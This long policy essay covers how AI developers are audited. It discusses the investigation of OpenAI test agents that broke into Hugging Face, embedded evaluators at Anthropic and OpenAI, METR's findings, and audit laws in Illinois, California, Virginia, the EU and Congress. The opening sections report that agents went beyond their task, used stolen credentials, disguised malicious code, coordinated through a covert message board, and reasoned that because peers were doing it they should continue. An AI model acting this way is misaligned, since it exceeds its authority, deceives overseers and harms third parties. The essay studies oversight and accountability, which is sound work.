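It made many ordinary mistakes. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the copies wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which often buried the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set for particular kinds of behaviour. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of these searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks.

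Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the submission a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

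The investigators saw no case of Sol lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Cotra said the same in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

The findings about timing are better supported than those about motives. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators' software estimated the times from clues in the text. OpenAI supplied the true times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Nobody had a similar record of the agents' motives to check against. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depends heavily on Sol's reading, although OpenAI's researchers had the same impression. A model biased toward innocent explanations of the agents' behavior would be particularly likely to get this wrong.

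A second model could have provided a check on the first. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack. An auditor could run such a model on the custodian's premises, give it a few hundred of the same records, and read those for which the two models' results differ.

### A good precedent, or too much consent?

Wijk and colleagues wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and its busy staff answered their questions. When their test showed that the data was incomplete, the company supplied more, although it could have declined. The public had a detailed outside account about six weeks after the attack.

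Others wanted an investigation that did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. On 30 July, during the first visit, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation, MeriTalk reported. In an opinion article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

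OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators access, but the next company may refuse, or agree but choose narrower questions. Cotra also told Axios that the industry needs "rules of the road" that someone enforces "uniformly and fairly".

Legal powers would have been most useful for examining the company's own decisions. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board and as a way to move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Another team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The agreed dates included 27 June, but none of the seven questions covered the staff's decisions. A crash investigator would normally want to know who decided that the test need not be stopped, what they knew, and whether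 anyone objected.

Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI's conduct. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and said the company had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

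Compulsory powers also have drawbacks. OpenAI's researchers might have spoken less freely under oath with a lawyer beside them, and the company might have argued over each request instead of sending more data within days. A law could keep some of that speed by letting a company invite outsiders first, while requiring it to preserve its records for an official investigation.

### Software as the suspect

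OpenAI had reason to want the agents' conduct understood, because the agents had broken into its own network as well as Hugging Face's. Its employees could extract the agents' transcripts without incriminating themselves or their managers, which a custodian's employees could not do if their director were the suspect.

The transcripts also provided unusually good evidence of the agents' motives because they included the agents' reasoning. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People rarely write out their reasoning in a chemistry query, so an auditor would have to learn an employee's motives from approvals, interviews and the employee's other work.

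## Outside evaluators stationed at Anthropic and OpenAI

The three investigators who read OpenAI's agent transcripts had six days on site. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun letting outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, work inside the companies for weeks or months with access to some internal systems. These evaluators could, in principle, check who uses a restricted AI system and what they ask it. So far, the companies have mostly invited them to study how AI models behave, not how employees use them.

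### A trial at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote the public report, but the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

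The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement on earlier arrangements. But the older kind of agreement was still in use in June 2026, when METR (2026) opened its summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post.

The four-company agreement also had a weakness, because a company could read its private report and then leave without METR disclosing it, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its confidential information. If ten companies joined such an assessment and three left after reading about serious problems, the public would read about seven companies with modest problems and never learn of the other three.

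METR disclosed other compromises but stands by its conclusions. Its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR lists these omissions among the effects of protecting its relationships, so readers cannot tell how many of the weak claims it would have cut anyway.

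### The September pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners stationed inside large banks.

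Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant part of the accord as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise while giving the evaluators far less access than its employees have.

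Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations for its own programme:

- METR
- Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models would secretly work against their developers
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour
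- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

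### What the agreements allow

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the main terms at Anthropic. For OpenAI, the details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
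|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Not given | Not given, but OpenAI approves each person |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Not given | Six weeks from early December |
| Open to view | Internal tools, much as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Samples from one large training run and its monitoring records | A few models, selected alignment tests, past training and test transcripts, safety documents |
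| Payment | No cash, but free use of models | Not given | No cash, under METR's general policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction right | Set categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Not given | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Company attestation | Not given | Needed for facts learned from employees, unless Apollo can establish them independently | Not given | Not given |
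| Right to describe limits | May disclose redactions and whether they mattered | Yes, including refused attestations | Not given | Yes, including refused requests for access |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides whether a passage belongs to a category that it may redact. Narrow categories, such as the size of a training run, leave little room for abuse, but a broad one, such as "commercially sensitive information", could cover almost anything embarrassing.

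Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one of them. A restricted AI system is by definition unreleased to the public, so an auditor who accepted the same rule might be unable to publish anything about it. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions. Transluce can therefore bypass OpenAI's executives, which would matter if an executive were under suspicion, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

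METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment, and OpenAI supplies Transluce's devices, which helps prevent leaks. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

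If evaluators use the company's machines, the company may also be able to read their notes, as the CIA could read the Senate investigators' drafts. Evaluators can avoid this by writing their notes on a separate computer run by a third party.

### Whose queries can the evaluators read?

METR's access at Anthropic is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but it is unclear from this description whether METR may open individual queries from an engineer or executive. For a report published in November, METR examined data on AI usage across the company, but there is no mention in accounts of its work of reading particular employees' queries.

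At OpenAI, Apollo may come closest to reading employees' queries. It will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to its monitoring systems and to behaviour they had flagged. A record of such behaviour would presumably include the employee's request that started the task, so Apollo could see some queries this way.

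But those monitors check for a model that defies its instructions. If a director asks for help with something forbidden and the model complies, the exchange is outside what they check for. Apollo could therefore do all the work it agreed to and never see the misuse that an auditor of a restricted AI system most needs to find.

The monitors also miss things they are meant to catch. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders tried to defeat a company's monitoring of its agents. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI and also found a number of vulnerabilities. Evaluators should therefore ask for a random sample of records as well as the flagged ones.

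METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and sample its transcripts, which should mostly contain training tasks rather than questions employees asked for their own purposes. Transluce will read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and its published terms do not mention employees' own queries. The access lists set out by Apollo, Transluce and Mowshowitz do not mention executives' queries either.

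A later agreement could fix this by giving evaluators access to every query to a named system, whoever made it. Amodei's pledge gives some basis for requesting that access, because it makes evaluators responsible for checking that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments. If one of those limits who may use a model, an evaluator can hardly check compliance without usage records.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence redacted

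On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment of Anthropic since the pledges. It had tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent roughly 27 person-weeks working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, compared with less than four for the August visits to OpenAI. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI usage.

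Most of the work took place before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, so the report is only a partial test of the new arrangement. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and relied on records and interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In the main analysis, a combined benchmark score was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup at the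 time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* omits many of the reasons METR settled on two. According to its opening redaction statement, Anthropic had let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any findings depended significantly on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

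Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded in a post that outsiders would find it harder to verify METR's work, but said that competitors could use the hidden details to speed up their own research. Brinsa quotes the post from an Associated Press story. METR repeated Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

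Anthropic's reason is believable. A list of the methods that sped up its research would be valuable to competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI development would not want it to spread either. But Anthropic could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely embarrassing. Readers cannot tell whether it did, and other researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

The disclosure was still useful because it lets readers know to treat METR's conclusion as expert opinion. METR said the redactions had removed information important to that conclusion, whereas the investigators who reported on OpenAI's agents said the redactions in their report had removed almost nothing important to theirs. Headlines and summaries can easily omit that caution. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without the limit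 to well-specified tasks.

An auditor of hazardous usage records should also expect heavy redactions, because the queries that best prove misconduct may be the most dangerous to publish. A second cleared auditor, chosen by someone other than the custodian, could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. The public still could not check the evidence, but the result would depend on more than one organisation's judgement.

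### The private report and the public one

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

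The public sentence was accurate about the central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed this out, and doing so required no hazardous or commercially valuable detail.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review describes all the redactions that were important to it, so here the redaction right did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with the company that had given it access.

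### Facts that need the company's signature

Evaluators who sit near employees will hear things in conversation that no document contains. Apollo may not publish this information unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI confirms it formally in writing (a "company attestation"). If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an evaluator that queries from the director's office bypass the usage log. The evaluator asks the company to attest to this. If it does, the evaluator can publish the fact, and the company cannot later dismiss it as gossip. If it refuses, the evaluator can look for the gap in the records, but may not have access to the records that would prove it. The public might learn only that the company refused to confirm something important about its logging.

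Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer can be wrong about another team's system, and an unguarded remark over lunch is weak evidence for a serious accusation. But a request for attestation reveals to the company what the evaluator has heard. If only four people know how the director's queries are routed, it also nearly identifies the source. An agreement could let the evaluator take such requests to a board committee instead of the managers concerned.

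Evaluators at OpenAI also face limits on whom they can talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

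The rule about unapproved employees will probably discourage tips, which are important for uncovering fraud. An employee is unlikely to complain about a manager if the evaluator must first notify the company. Pre-approval works well for technical questions, where OpenAI knows which engineer has the answer. For complaints, evaluators need a channel that the company does not monitor.

OpenAI has also dismissed three researchers, accusing them of sharing information with METR. The researchers deny the accusation. Employees who hear about a dismissal like this may decide it is safer not to speak to evaluators at all, even when they are allowed to. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to punish leaks, including leaks to well-meaning evaluators, but both companies could reduce this fear by giving all staff a written list of what they may tell an evaluator without asking first, and by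 having someone outside management decide whether a disclosure broke the rules.

### When the access changes

In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which OpenAI disputes. Such disagreements are likely whenever the terms of access are flexible. OpenAI bases access on what it thinks each evaluation needs, and it planned Apollo's work in stages, so an evaluator might think its access has been cut when the company believes it is following the original plan.

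A dated list of systems and records, signed by both sides before the work began, would let an outsider see which account was right. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and that right is most useful in a dispute like this one. Transluce has promised to publish every request it makes for further access, whether OpenAI approved it, and how the answer affected its conclusions. Other evaluators should do the same, because if a company approves 19 requests and refuses one, the refusal may well be the most informative item.

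### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of its objections still apply.

METR has written that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's financial criteria for evaluators rule out holding equity in the company. A rule modelled on accounting would also require each evaluator to declare close friendships and past relationships, and would keep those with conflicts off the team. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, but it would be better for someone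 other than the audited company to do this.

Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but confirms that they have given it access and free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR all along, but admits that this is impossible to prove.

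METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the RAND grant is part of that total, it accounts for about a seventh, so METR could probably survive without it. The tokens are harder to replace, because an evaluator searching thousands of long transcripts needs a lot of computing. Buying that computing from the audited company with independent money would create less of a conflict of interest than accepting it for free.

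METR's record is the best reply to the charge of bias, because it has published criticism that an organisation wanting only to please Anthropic would not have published. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

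METR's disagreements with Anthropic have mostly been about evidence and thresholds. It has not yet had to accuse a named executive of misconduct, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

Whether Gyges's complaint about staff numbers holds depends on the task. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, with millions of customers. No team of six could follow everything that happens there. But a restricted AI system might have only 200 users. Six people working for four months do two years of work in total, which is enough to read 259,000 records. If ten queries in a million were improper, reading that many would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a system of that size, getting permission to read the log would be a bigger obstacle than a lack of staff.

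The objection that Gyges ranks last seems to me the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The evaluators know this, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected its four-company report. Publicity offers some protection, since Anthropic would have to explain why it had expelled a team that Amodei had promised to admit. But a company could instead refuse a few requests, delay a few others and wait for the evaluators to choose an easier subject.

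Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money could replace the free tokens and the grants from Anthropic's investors. Evaluators would also need a legal right to remain on site after finding something the company wanted to hide.

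## What laws and proposed standards let an AI auditor see

Embedded evaluators see what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show them, but a law could give an auditor access that a company cannot withdraw. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition in October 2026, credits Illinois, California and Virginia with starting this work. The coalition advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones. Its headline somewhat overstates the states' progress, because only the Illinois law requires an AI developer to have an audit, and no developer has to hire an auditor before 2028.

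| Instrument | Status | Key date | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Covers internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Law | Audits from 1 January 2028 | The developer | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Not specified | Only if another state law does |
| California SB 813 | Law | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Any developer that wants an audit | No compulsory audits |
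| Virginia HB 797 | Law, but orders only a study | Study due 1 November 2026 | Nobody | No audits |
| EU AI Act | Law | Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission chooses | Disputed |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal in the US Congress | None yet | The government would choose | Depends on the final text |
| AI Assurance Levels | Researchers' proposal | None | Private auditors, with payment still open | Yes |

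### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out its procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage,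 in a single incident. The definition covers expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, as well as the developer's own use of the model. An auditor checks each year whether the company has complied.

The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the Act. To protect secrets, the company may make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid notes and copies, and require confidentiality. These rules are sensible for hazardous content, but the Act does not stop the company from supplying the auditor's computer and reading what the auditor writes on it, as the CIA could with the Senate's investigators.

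The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor every year, so the auditor has the same reason as a financial auditor to avoid upsetting the client.

Whether the auditor could demand all 1,000,000 queries made by the 200 staff depends on what the company promises in its framework. If it promises that only approved staff may ask about pathogens, and only for approved projects, the auditor can hardly check this without the log. If it promises to train staff in responsible use, attendance sheets might be enough. Because the company writes the framework, it can limit what it will later have to show. Publication restrains it somewhat, because outsiders can criticise a thin framework and the company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

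The Act does not require developers to log queries or keep the logs, so an auditor might find logs for only the last 30 days. It also does not require a cloud provider to disclose how much computing the developer used. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could lead an auditor to seek outside confirmation, much as financial auditors write to banks. But few standards exist for AI auditing. The Transparency Coalition counts only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, a voluntary one that NIST released in 2023 and is now updating.

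The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The listed violations include failing to have an audit, but not refusing an auditor access to records. The attorney general could still argue that an audit without the records does not meet the law's requirement.

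### Reporting the director

Suppose the auditor discovers that the director made the ten improper queries. The auditor's report goes to the company and must describe material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

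The director's employees could therefore cite public safety to remove the account of the queries, and that reason might be partly true. They would have to describe the kind of information they had cut and justify the cut, as far as safety allowed, so the attorney general might learn that something was missing but not who had done what. Officials who ask for the report get it with the same redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the Act does not explain how.

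Employees have a better way to report problems than the auditor does. Those who handle the risk of serious incidents may go directly to the attorney general, the state agency or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. They can also complain anonymously inside the company, which must share these complaints every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the complaint. The auditor has no equivalent protection and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

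A separate duty to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours would not help much either. Most of the definition requires death, injury or other harm, and the rest concerns a model that deceives its developer. Ten improper queries would meet neither test until somebody used the answers. California's earlier safety law, SB 53, has a similarly narrow definition, and Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting.

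Some custodians fall outside the Illinois Act. It covers whoever trained the model, so a company that bought exclusive use of someone else's system would have no audit duty. Its definition of a "person" also leaves out government bodies. If a federal agency ran the restricted system, outsiders would have to rely on an inspector general or on GAO's statutory right to records.

### Registered auditors in California, a study in Virginia

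California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors more than AI companies. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work, and nobody may audit a former employer within 12 months of leaving a job connected with the subject of the audit.

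An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after it ends. This matters because the field is small and AI companies can probably pay far more than auditors can.

AB 1405 gives auditors no right to any record. Its most useful requirement is that the audit report list "any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". An auditor who had seen only 30 days of a year's log would have to say so in the report. However, the report goes only to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The law protects an auditor's employees who tell the state that the auditor has broken the law's rules, but it does not mention an auditor who wants to report the client.

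The second law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) orders a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical skill and independence, and must have a procedure for suspending or removing an auditor after failures, including cybersecurity lapses. This procedure would be valuable where auditors handle hazardous content. But the law expressly lets developers choose not to hire one of these auditors. The main incentive to do so is that a court may treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

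Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organisations for AI. HB 797 took effect on 1 July 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether the state could set up a framework for these organisations and, if the commission recommends one, whether licensing would be feasible. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provided $25,000 for the work. The study concerns whether AI models and applications meet standards for preventing injury and property damage, so even if the commission recommends a framework, the resulting audits might examine models rather than the people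 using them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals gained little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Illinois went further in July 2026, but its audit mainly measures a company against the company's own framework.

### What the European Commission can demand

In the European Union, a public authority chooses the investigator. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained these powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

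Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act let the Commission request a provider's documents and other information it needs to judge compliance. It can also appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. Officials and experts must protect trade secrets. The Commission could argue that it needs a query log, but it would have to connect the log to one of the provider's duties under the Act.

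Supplying incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine. A custodian that deleted ten records before answering the Commission would risk a penalty even if nobody proved that the queries were improper. The Commission would still have to discover the deletion, and access to a model does not reveal which questions people asked it last year. If the Commission discovered the director's misuse, it would not need the company's permission to act.

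The larger obstacle is that the Act may not cover a restricted system at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An explanatory passage also suggests that a model is not on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

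That view is open to two good objections. First, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and a test whose agents enter another company's servers arguably counts as such testing. Second, a company that uses an unreleased model to build the products it sells may be using it for something essential to a service. Neither objection fits the running example well. If the 200 staff use the system only to answer scientific questions and the custodian sells nothing based on it, the custodian has a strong case that the Act does not apply to it.

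For models on the market, the Commission plans to focus on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice are following it, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission has told signatories they can expect "increased trust". It therefore seems unlikely to demand a company's complete usage log early on unless an incident prompts it to.

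### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is only a proposal. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline in the US House of Representatives on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger rules. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

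Such evaluators could avoid the main weakness of the voluntary contracts, since a company could not expel them for an unwelcome finding. They would also work for a government with power to act, so a report about the director would not have to go through the director's office. Of these instruments, this one could come closest to providing what is needed in the running example.

What evaluators could see would depend largely on the law's wording, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November. If the law told evaluators to look for unsafe models, a company could refuse to show them what its executives had asked a model that worked as intended. A clause giving evaluators every usage record of any model the developer restricts would settle this. Evaluators would also need outside evidence, such as computing totals, to check that the records were complete. If the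 government itself were using the restricted system, its evaluators would be checking their own employer and would face the difficulties that inspectors general have had.

### How sure an auditor can be

Laws that require "an audit" don't specify how thorough it must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to define this, though the levels have no legal force. They want every frontier developer to start at the first level, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about one particular system. They propose the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. There, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. At the third and fourth levels, the auditor assumes progressively less and examines all the relevant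 systems, procedures and risks.

An auditor at the first level would probably accept the million-query log as the custodian supplied it. At the second level, the auditor could compare the log with records of how the company allocated its computing power. Brundage and colleagues include these records in the access they want, along with governance records and staff interviews. But a director who can delete queries might also be able to alter the computing records, and only an audit at the fourth level, which is not yet feasible, could rule that out. For a single system with 200 users, however, a meter outside the custodian's control might show that the log is complete long before anyone can rule out deception across a whole company.

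The proposal to divide material among the audit team's members would suit this case. Two cleared auditors could read the suspicious queries while four colleagues checked approvals and total computing use without seeing hazardous text. Findings should also expire when the facts behind them change. If the custodian replaced its logging software in March, a finding from the previous December that the log was complete would lapse until someone tested the new software.

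Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They want a body like the one that oversees US financial auditors to supervise AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They would send regulators the full report only in some cases, but an auditor who suspected the director would need sending it to be compulsory.

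### Access is only one of the auditor's needs

More access does not always produce a better audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each auditor could see inside the model under test, how many queries it could use, and how large the auditor was. They looked for combinations of the three that worked equally well. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, a company and its auditor can trade access against queries.

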